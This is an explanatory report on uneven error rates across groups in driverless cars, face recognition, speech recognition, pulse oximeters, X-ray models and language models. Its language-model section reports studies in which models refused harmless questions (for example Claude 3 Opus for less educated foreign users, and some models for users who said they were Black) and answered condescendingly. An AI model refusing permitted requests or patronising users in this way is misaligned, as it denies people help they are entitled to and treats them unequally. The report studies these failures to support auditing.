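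Outside researchers reached a similar overall result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 68% fewer of these than with human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The comparison covers only a limited range of driving, since Waymo's taxis keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) noted.

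IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies, which must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Without a measure of exposure, nobody can tell whether a company with few crashes is safe or has driven very little. The same problem affects comparisons between groups of people, for which even miles are a poor measure, because a car could drive a million miles and rarely encounter a wheelchair user.

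### What is known about children and wheelchair users

Waymo's table separates pedestrians from cyclists and motorcyclists, but not children from adults or wheelchair users from people on foot. Dividing the pedestrian crashes by age would reveal little, because there are only seven. If children made up a tenth of encounters and faced the same risk as adults, three or more of the seven would involve a child about 3% of the time. One or two crashes involving a child would not show that children face a higher risk than adults.

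With so few crashes in total, Waymo cannot have had more than seven with any group of pedestrians. If human drivers would have had ten with children over that distance, then children did better with Waymo, however its seven were split between groups. This reasoning fails for smaller groups. Human drivers might have had only one crash with a wheelchair user, in which case Waymo's record would be worse if two of its seven involved wheelchair users.

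Crash counts can also miss a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents occurred after the date on which Waymo said it had fully installed a software fix.

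Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the recall is not evidence that its cars injure children more often than adults. But the rule about school buses exists because children may cross in front of them, so a car that breaks the rule puts children in particular at risk, even if it detects children as reliably as adults.

The evidence on wheelchair users is much thinner. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) describes a researcher who tested a model with images of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should proceed through the junction, where it would have hit her. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal. It shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether it would happen in a car with other sensors.

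Moura argues that such failures result from design decisions, such as treating disabled people as "edge cases" and leaving them out of datasets, and not from some people being harder to recognise. This is too strong as a general claim, since size, light and obstructions do affect detection. It is more convincing in this case, because the woman moved in an unusual way but was not hard to see. Even if the detector found her, a planner could still mispredict her path if it relied on the direction she faced.

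Moura wants datasets to include more disabled people, but warns that collecting the images could add to the surveillance they already face. The brief also recommends that disabled people take part in audits. They could identify ways of moving that a developer would not think to test.

### How human drivers distribute risk

Human drivers do not treat all pedestrians alike either. In *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had Black and white men wait to cross at a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. Twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer than the white men. The experiment covered only one city and measured yielding, not collisions.

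A driverless car with no weakness related to skin tone could remove this inequality. It could also introduce a new one, for example between people wearing ordinary clothes and people wearing reflective strips. A comparison with human drivers therefore has to cover each group separately, because a lower total does not show which groups benefited.

### Rival standards for the same figures

Whether nine adult and five child collisions are acceptable depends on the standard. Suppose that over the same million encounters human drivers would hit 36 adults and 10 children. Suppose also that the developer can make only one of three improvements. Better braking at night would mostly help adults, since few children are out then. Driving more slowly near schools would help children. Retraining the detector mainly on children would also help them, but it would then miss more adults.

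| | Adults hit | Children hit | Total | Child's risk ÷ adult's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 36 | 10 | 46 | 2.5 |
| The car now | 9 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| With better night braking | 4 | 5 | 9 | 11.3 |
| With slower driving near schools | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| With retraining on children | 18 | 2 | 20 | 1 |

The present car fails the standard of **equal risk per encounter**, and only retraining on children meets it. But retraining would double the number of adults hit, while slower driving near schools would protect children just as well without harming any adults. Even a car that hit 45 adults and 5 children would meet the standard, because everyone's risk would be 1 in 20,000. Anyone who wants equal risk in order to protect people also needs a rule against achieving it by making others less safe.

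The result also depends on how exposure is measured. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report by a European Commission expert group, proposes reducing strong disparities in harm relative to time on the road, which is less demanding than full equality. If children accounted for a tenth of encounters but a twentieth of time on the road, their risk per hour would be 10.6 times that of adults, compared with 5 times per encounter. On either measure, the proposal would give the developer a reason to act, for example by making the vehicles drive more slowly near schools.

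**No group worse off than with human drivers.** The present car meets this standard, and so would all three improvements, so it cannot help the developer choose between them. It can still serve as a minimum. If human drivers would hit only four children, the present car would fail, even though it would still cut the total from 40 to 14. People who might otherwise be put at greater risk to make everyone else safer have good reason to insist on that protection.

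However, a car can meet this standard while relative inequality grows. Here the ratio between a child's risk and an adult's doubles from 2.5 to 5, because adults gain more from the change. The standard also allows whatever inequality human drivers already produce. If drivers are more likely to hit Black pedestrians, a car that reproduced the difference would pass. The comparison also has to be kept up to date, because automatic braking is improving in ordinary cars, and a driverless car that was safer than human drivers in 2019 may no longer be.

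**Lowest total harm.** Better night braking is the best choice by this standard, with nine people hit. Its defenders can say that it spares five people, while slower driving near schools spares three, and that each person counts equally. In one of Goodall's examples, a car that always minimises harm must hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair. In another, a car keeps a longer distance behind vehicles likely to cause worse damage, and could end up hitting small, cheap cars more often. If people on low incomes owned most of those cars, the policy could look discriminatory, although its purpose was safety.

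The helmet objection is weaker against better night braking, which penalises nobody for being careful and leaves children's risk unchanged. The problem with this improvement is that the people already most at risk gain nothing from it.

**Giving priority to those most at risk** favours slower driving near schools. This cuts a child's risk from 5 to 2 in 100,000 without raising an adult's, but two more people are hit in total than with better night braking. Goodall suggested a similar principle for cases in which death becomes likely. The value placed on preventing a death would rise faster than the probability of that death. Reducing one large risk would then count for more than reducing many tiny ones by the same total.

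A simple way to do this is to square each person's risk before adding the risks up. With encounters counted in units of 100,000, the present car scores 9 × 1² for adults and 1 × 5² for children, a total of 34. Better night braking would lower the score to about 27 and slower driving near schools to 13, while retraining on children would raise it to 40. Squaring also limits the priority, since a large enough increase in adult risk would outweigh a gain for children. But the crash data don't show that squaring is the right weighting, and a developer who used it would have to defend it as a moral choice.

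Slower driving near schools is the strongest option here. It reduces the total, makes no group worse off and more than halves the highest risk, although it lengthens some journeys and does not give the lowest total. A regulator would need collision rates for each group to reach that conclusion about a real fleet, because total crashes and miles allow a comparison of overall harm but do not show whether children gained as much as adults.

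## Error gaps in face recognition, speech recognition and medical devices

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the error endangers that pedestrian. In other systems, who is harmed depends on what the system is used for. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, gives examples from face recognition. If police search a database with a crime-scene photograph and the software misses the culprit's entry, the culprit benefits. If the software at an office door fails to recognise an employee, the employee has to try again or find another way in. A false match at an airport gate could let a stowaway board at the airline's expense, while a false match against a stadium's watchlist harms a bystander.

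The table gives the harmful error in each of five uses.

| Use | Error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Police search for a suspect | False match | Police question or arrest an innocent person |
| Face check before using a service | Missed match | The service locks out a rightful user |
| Automatic transcript of a medical visit | Wrong, missing or invented words | The patient's record is false |
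| Blood oxygen reading | Reading too high | Doctors withhold treatment |
| Automatic sorting of X-rays | Missed disease | The patient waits or goes home untreated |

The severity of an error also depends on the setting. NIST describes a missed match at a door as an inconvenience, which is fair if a guard can let the person in. But a courier could lose a day's pay from the same error if the delivery app requires a face match before every shift and offers no other way to verify identity.

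### How one threshold gives groups different false-match rates

A face recognition system first has to find a face in the image. This is a separate task called face detection, which Moussi and colleagues studied. The system then turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list from another photograph to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the decision threshold, the system reports a match. The score is not a probability, so an operator cannot put it straight into the cost formula for thresholds.

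The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold. Suppose pairs of different people in group A mostly score between 10 and 30, while pairs in group B mostly score between 20 and 40, because the software is worse at telling group B's faces apart. A threshold of 35 produces almost no false matches in group A and many in group B. Systems usually apply one threshold to everyone because they cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph.

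If two photographs of the same person also score higher in group B, the system will miss fewer true matches in that group and so lock its members out less often. NIST illustrates this pattern with a group that has more false matches and fewer misses than another at the same threshold.

Error rates can differ greatly between groups. Grother (2026) reported in *Face Recognition* that, at a single threshold, a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

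Even small rates matter in a police search, because the software compares one photograph with everyone in a database. If the comparisons are independent, then for a person who is not in the database

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

where f is the false-match rate and N is the number of people in the database. NIST gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database, and software that never confuses the sexes. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. A search for a woman who is not in the database then has about an 18% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, although women make up only a fifth of the database. The formula does not fit every product, because some search a database without comparing every pair separately.

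Missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on image quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin, or photograph very tall or short people at an angle. False matches vary between groups even in excellent photographs, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from some groups. Grother observed that some algorithms developed in China have low false-match rates for Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. Better lighting could therefore reduce the gap in missed matches without reducing the gap in false matches.

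### From Gender Shades to NIST's current tests

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made such gaps widely known. It tested three commercial tools that classify faces as male or female, a different task from face recognition, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three tools was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

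These gaps soon narrowed. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' tools and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Tools from two companies that were not in the first audit had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The difference suggests that public criticism helped, but the retest used the same photographs as the first audit, so the improvement may have been smaller for other faces.

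*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to disability. Two commercial tools each classified 85% of males with Down syndrome as male, compared with 94% and 97% of other males. All the males with Down syndrome whom the tools misclassified were children or teenagers. The two sets of photographs differed in their mix of ages, so age may explain part of the gap.

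NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) examined recognition itself, including demographic effects in searches of a whole database, which earlier research had not examined. It tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

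In its current database tests, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match. It then runs searches for other groups at the same threshold. In one example, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, so roughly 40% of such searches return a false match. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high. NIST also cites results in which no group's rate is more than three times that of eastern European women.

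The make-up of the database explains part of these differences. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. NIST's approximate correction divides each group's rate by the number of its members in the database, which reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The database contained only 10,675 West African women, and for them the correction widens the gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold.

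NIST concludes that the leading algorithms are very accurate but still generally make more errors for some groups than others, and that groups differ much more in false matches than in misses. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, and for women, the old and the very young, with exceptions. Some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019, so a buyer can choose a product with smaller ones. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups are also shrinking in the newest software for estimating age, a different task from recognising a person.

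Miss rates also still differ between groups. Grother reported that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when searching for people whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. The algorithm was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, so a service that relies on old photographs would more often fail to recognise its youngest adult users.

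### The British police threshold

False face recognition matches have led to wrongful arrests. Grother cites those of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. In a British case, police measured the error gap between groups and then weighed this danger against the software's usefulness.

British police can use facial recognition to compare a suspect's photograph with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that a review commissioned by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had found the system more likely to suggest incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed these events from police documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

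The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office released a test by the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory had examined the software then in use, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. The AI Incident Database reproduces the laboratory's figures, at a lower threshold setting, for the share of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the database.

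| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At this setting, 99 of 1,000 such searches for Black women would return false matches. For white women, about one would, since Wilding and Boffey report that the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times as high at certain settings.

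The combined rate for Black people depends heavily on what share of them are women. Judging from the rates for each sex, slightly more than half of the Black people in the test were women. If 85% of real searches for Black suspects concerned men, the combined rate would be about 1.8% rather than 5.5%. That would still be far above the rate for white people in the test, which even Black men alone exceeded tenfold.

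The police had a serious reason for reversing the change. Of every 100 searches, 42 no longer produced anyone to investigate, and some of those lost leads would have pointed to the culprit. But the fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that returned any potential match, right or wrong. To judge the decision, the police chiefs would have needed to know, for each group, how many correct identifications the higher threshold lost and how many innocent people it kept off the lists. Wilding and Boffey published neither number.

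Before the review, a chief constable could have seen the threshold as a technical setting. After September 2024, the police chiefs knew that the lower threshold produced more leads and that its false matches disproportionately affected women, Black people and younger people. The software still had no rule about race, sex or age, but returning to that threshold now meant choosing to accept the unequal risk.

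An earlier test by the same laboratory found a similar effect in another police system. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the system produced no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or higher. At 0.60 to 0.62 it produced eight, with no significant difference between groups, but eight is too few to rule out a substantial gap. At 0.58 and 0.56 it produced more false matches, and significantly more for Black people than for Asian or white people.

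The Home Office's main defence is that trained officers check every result before anyone acts on it. According to police documents from November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

Later evidence weakens this defence. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results and acted inappropriately. Grother notes that people are also far worse than software at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar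 group.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had not known about the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office's *Summary* of the test states that the department has bought a new algorithm, which police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. That could narrow the gap without losing leads, as a higher threshold did. However, the inspectorate's 2026 report found that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

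### Speech recognition and false records

Auditors of speech recognition usually count errors word by word:

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. The measure gives every error the same weight. If a doctor says "no history of chest pain" and the system leaves out "no", the word error rate is 20%. Leaving "um" out of a five-word sentence also gives 20%, but only the first error gives the patient a false medical history.

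*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) was an influential early audit by race. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

The gap was just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary cannot fully explain it. They attributed it to the part of each system that processes sound. But the Black and white speakers came from different places and were recorded for separate collections, so regional accent or recording conditions may also have contributed.

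Large gaps remained in 2026. Kolluri and colleagues found one between Black and Asian speakers even before compressing their speech recogniser, and the dialect-related errors that Mojarad and Tang measured had not consistently declined. The audits from 2020 and 2026 show that higher average accuracy has not removed the racial gap, but they cannot show whether it has narrowed, because they used different recordings and compared different groups.

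Some speech recognition systems also transcribe words that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts they produced with OpenAI's Whisper. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% for other speakers. The researchers suggested that long pauses, which are common in the speech of people with aphasia, may cause these errors.

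This gap of half a percentage point is small compared with the racial gap in word errors, but each error may do more harm because an invented sentence can be harder to notice than a garbled word, which a reader can often spot and check. About 38% of the invented passages contained harmful material, such as violence or false claims about people.

### Pulse oximeters and delayed treatment

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of this light and can distort the reading. Doctors compare the reading with a threshold when they decide on treatment, so a capability gap in the device can cause harm in the same way as one in a detector, even if the device contains no AI.

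*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which would not normally cause alarm, the blood test sometimes showed a dangerously low oxygen saturation, below 88%. At one Michigan hospital, this happened with 11.7% of readings for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In a second set of records, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

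The device therefore missed a dangerously low oxygen level about three times as often in Black patients. These rates come from patients ill enough to need blood tests, so they do not apply to everyone who uses an oximeter. The records also listed patients' race rather than their skin tone, which varies widely among people of the same race.

A small average error can delay treatment. Suppose doctors give a drug when a patient's oximeter reading is 94% or lower. A patient with a true oxygen level of 93.5% should qualify, but an oximeter that reads 1.2 points too high shows 94.7%, so the patient does not. *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that oximeters overestimated Black patients' oxygen levels by an average of 1.2 points relative to white patients'. Doctors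 were slower to recognise that Black patients qualified for treatment, and in some cases never did.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed stricter testing of pulse oximeters in draft guidance. Its 2013 guidance had recommended testing at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. Two people are too few to estimate how well a device works for a whole group. The draft recommends that manufacturers test at least 150 people across the Monk skin-tone scale and show that a device performs similarly across skin tones. Better testing would reveal a gap before a device goes on sale, but it would not correct the oximeters that hospitals already own.

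### Chest X-rays and missed disease

When software reads X-rays to sort patients by urgency, the most dangerous error is marking a sick person as healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the models wrongly reported "no finding".

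The models generally made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rates were often even higher for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a radiologist should read first, sick patients from these groups would more often wait at the back of the queue.

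In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) questioned how much of this the models had caused, arguing that errors in the labels and differences between the groups' data could produce similar results. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a label could be wrong because the radiologist had missed a disease or because the software had misread the report. If such mistakes were more common for one group, the test would misstate the models' error rate for that group. A hospital could check this by asking several radiologists to re-read a sample of X-rays from each group without the original reports, and then recalculating the error rates.

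## Uneven answers and safeguards in language models

A user's spelling, dialect or language can affect a language model's answers, much as distance and light affect a pedestrian detector. Suppose a health service instructs its chatbot to answer every patient accurately and send anyone with warning signs to a doctor. One patient describes a tight chest in fluent English, and the chatbot tells her to call an ambulance. Another describes the same feeling in a language that was rare in the model's training data. The chatbot misinterprets the phrase as indigestion and recommends an antacid, so the second patient isn't protected even though the same instructions applied to both.

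A language model may serve some groups worse by giving them wrong or incomplete answers, refusing harmless questions, or replying condescendingly. Its safeguards (the training and filters meant to prevent harmful answers) may also work less reliably for them. An auditor should count these outcomes separately because one can become less common while another becomes more common. For example, a model that stops refusing one group's questions may start answering them wrongly.

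A capability gap can come from a competence gap, where the model is less able to understand some users or to write a good reply in their language. It can also come from a learned preference or stereotype, where the model can do the task equally well for everyone but responds differently to people who seem to belong to a certain group.

### Users described as less educated or foreign

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all now superseded. They asked each model 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, either alone or after a short biography of the user. In one experiment, the two biographies for each country were worded very similarly and differed only in the user's education. The table shows the share of science questions each model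 answered correctly.

| User's biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy was 25 points lower when the user's biography described a less educated Iranian than when it described a more educated one. The questions were identical, so Claude had the knowledge it needed in both cases. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this comparison, but with another set of biographies, its accuracy on science questions was 2 to 3 points lower for less educated users, whether they came from the United States, Iran or China.

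Llama 3-8B's accuracy fell by 21 points even with the biography of the more educated American. An auditor who compared only the scores for less educated users with the no-biography score would have mistaken this drop for a penalty on poor education. With the other set of biographies, however, the model scored 89% to 91% on science questions for highly educated users, slightly above its score with no biography, and 74% to 77% for less educated users.

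Claude also declined 10.9% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.0% for a less educated American and 3.6% with no biography. For example, it would not tell a less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs, though it answered correctly for others. Refusals count as incorrect answers, so they explain part of Claude's lower accuracy. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

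Some of the biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. In one, a Russian villager describes his fishing trips in broken English. People also rarely introduce themselves before asking a question, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar details about its users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but they tested models from 2024.

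### How spelling and tone change medical advice

Most users reveal something about themselves through how they write. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways, for instance by adding typing errors, stray spaces or dramatic, colloquial language. They checked whether four models, including GPT-4, advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. Because models can give different answers to the same message, the researchers also measured how often the advice changed when they ran the original message again.

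Typing errors changed the models' advice about managing at home 7.0 percentage points more often than a rerun did, and dramatic language 12.9 points more often. Dramatic language also made models 5.9 points more likely to tell patients to manage at home when they needed care. Overall accuracy did not change, because the errors shifted towards too little care. Stray spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men, although the researchers had removed cases in which sex mattered medically.

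A language model had written the dramatic versions and could have accidentally changed the medical facts. To address this problem, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with doctors in a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*. They collected 7,356 judgments from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than an individual physician did (90.5%). Dramatic language lowered GPT-4o's agreement rate by 10.1 points.

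The researchers then kept only the cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after rewriting. Averaged over four kinds of rewriting, the physicians' score rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. A change in the medical facts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, fell by only 1.3 points, but it started with the lowest score.

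The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, altered messages led to too little care. In the second, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting often increased this tendency, so an auditor has to count both kinds of error. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have been superseded, and the other models come from the same period, so these figures may not apply to current chatbots.

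### Thinner answers from newer models

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. They started with 60 low-risk health questions, such as what the age limits are for a vaccine, and wrote each in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial language, and with and without medical vocabulary. They also varied the openings and framings, which brought the total to 4,320 prompts.

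The five models answered essentially every question and did not show the pattern of refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Opus. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five models left out more information when the wording of a question suggested that the user knew little about health. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), such wording worsened the score for missing information by 0.12 points on average. The answers also contained fewer concrete next steps.

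The effect of phrasing was consistent but small. The average scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.79 points, so the choice of model mattered almost seven times as much as the phrasing. The questions were low-risk, but the same omission could matter more in an emergency. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B gave slightly fuller answers to Chinese prompts than to English ones, so using a language other than English is not always a disadvantage.

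Non-native English can lower the quality of answers to ordinary requests too. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate Chinese users' real requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They sent 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and rated the prompts from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation). Each additional point on a dimension kept in the final analysis was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times as large were about 0.21 points better.

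The models rarely copied a user's spelling mistakes, but poorly organised prompts tended to produce poorly organised answers. Someone who uses a chatbot to make up for weak English may therefore get weaker writing than a fluent user. The evidence is limited because a model imitated the non-native writers, and because a prompt with a low score for content may ask for less. The researchers partly addressed the second problem by comparing pairs of requests with similar meanings. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones.

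### Accuracy across languages

The gaps are much larger between widely used languages and those with little text for training. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared six families of models on a test where guessing would score 50%. The largest Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models scored 98.6% and 98.9% in the languages with the most resources. In the languages with the fewest, the largest model in every family scored between 60% and 69%.

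These low scores look better than they are. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/2

so k = 2 × score − 1. A score of 98.6% means that the model knows about 97% of the answers, while scores of 60% to 69% correspond to only 20% to 38%. Real models don't divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, but the calculation shows how much of the lower scores chance could explain.

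The Gemma scores come from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Assistant training lowered scores for languages at every resource level, and lowered them more for languages with fewer resources. A developer could therefore widen the gap between languages while making the model more useful in English.

Translation has improved quickly in low-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026) compared models by release date and found that the average translation score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34, partly because high-resource scores were already near the top of the scale. The best recent models score about 0.74 on low-resource languages, which is still below the average for high-resource languages.

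Developers can miss the remaining gap if they choose the wrong test. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) examined a popular multilingual test made of translated mathematics problems. Models' scores on it correlated strongly (0.94) with their scores on similar problems in English, but almost not at all with users' ratings of the models' answers in other languages. Most errors came from faulty reasoning, and the models usually reasoned in English whatever the language of the question. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can write a clear answer in a language such as Thai.

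The researchers proposed a new test that involves translating a passage into another language and back, then checking what changed. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on sequences of high-resource languages and below 50 on low-resource ones. Translators usually treat a score below 80 as needing human review. The test's results closely matched users' ratings, but that comparison covered only six model versions and seven widely spoken languages, so it doesn't show how well the test predicts users' experience in the languages where models do worst.

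### When safeguards work unevenly

Safeguards also depend on the model understanding the user. If a model misreads a message, it may fail to recognise that the user is in danger, or refuse a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one. Both errors are more likely in a language the model has barely learned, so good safety results in English do not show that the safeguards work in other languages. If a company releases a chatbot in 50 languages after testing its safeguards in five, it does not know how well they protect speakers of the other 45.

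Differences can arise within English too. For *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, which were asked to complete text from Wikipedia in one sentence. The models refused more often when users stated that they were Black. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English and the user stated no identity, the responses were less cautious and more negative, particularly about politics and religion. The models were therefore too cautious with one group and not cautious enough with another. But the study used only one wording of the instruction for each dialect, and it was more casual than the standard version, so informality may explain some of the difference.

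Other tests have found smaller differences in refusals between dialects, or none. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B refused to judge the writers of 42% of tweets in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. Two other models almost never refused. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found no sign that any of them refused one dialect more than another. The models still reproduced racial stereotypes when they labelled text, so equal refusal rates do not mean equal treatment.

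Developers also report their own refusal rates. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It reports that the models very rarely refused harmless requests on topics including user wellbeing and bias, with results broadly similar to those of earlier models. This suggests that frequent refusals like those of Claude 3 Opus are no longer typical, but an overall rate can hide a gap between groups. If a model refused 10% of harmless questions from a group that sent 2% of the prompts, and 0.1% of everyone else's, its overall rate would be only 0.3%. To show that the gap has closed, a developer would have to publish the rate for each language or group.

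### How to run a paired-prompt audit

An auditor can isolate the effect of one feature on a language model's answers by asking the same question twice and changing only that feature, such as the spelling, dialect, language or stated nationality. The effect of age is hard to isolate in street photographs because the people in them differ in many ways at once.

The auditor first needs questions with answers that experts have agreed on in advance, and a checklist of what a good answer must contain. The set should include harmless questions that an overly cautious model might refuse, and messages that call for special care, such as one from a patient with warning signs. The auditor should send every prompt to the same version of the model, with the same settings and system instructions, because an update halfway through could look like a difference between groups.

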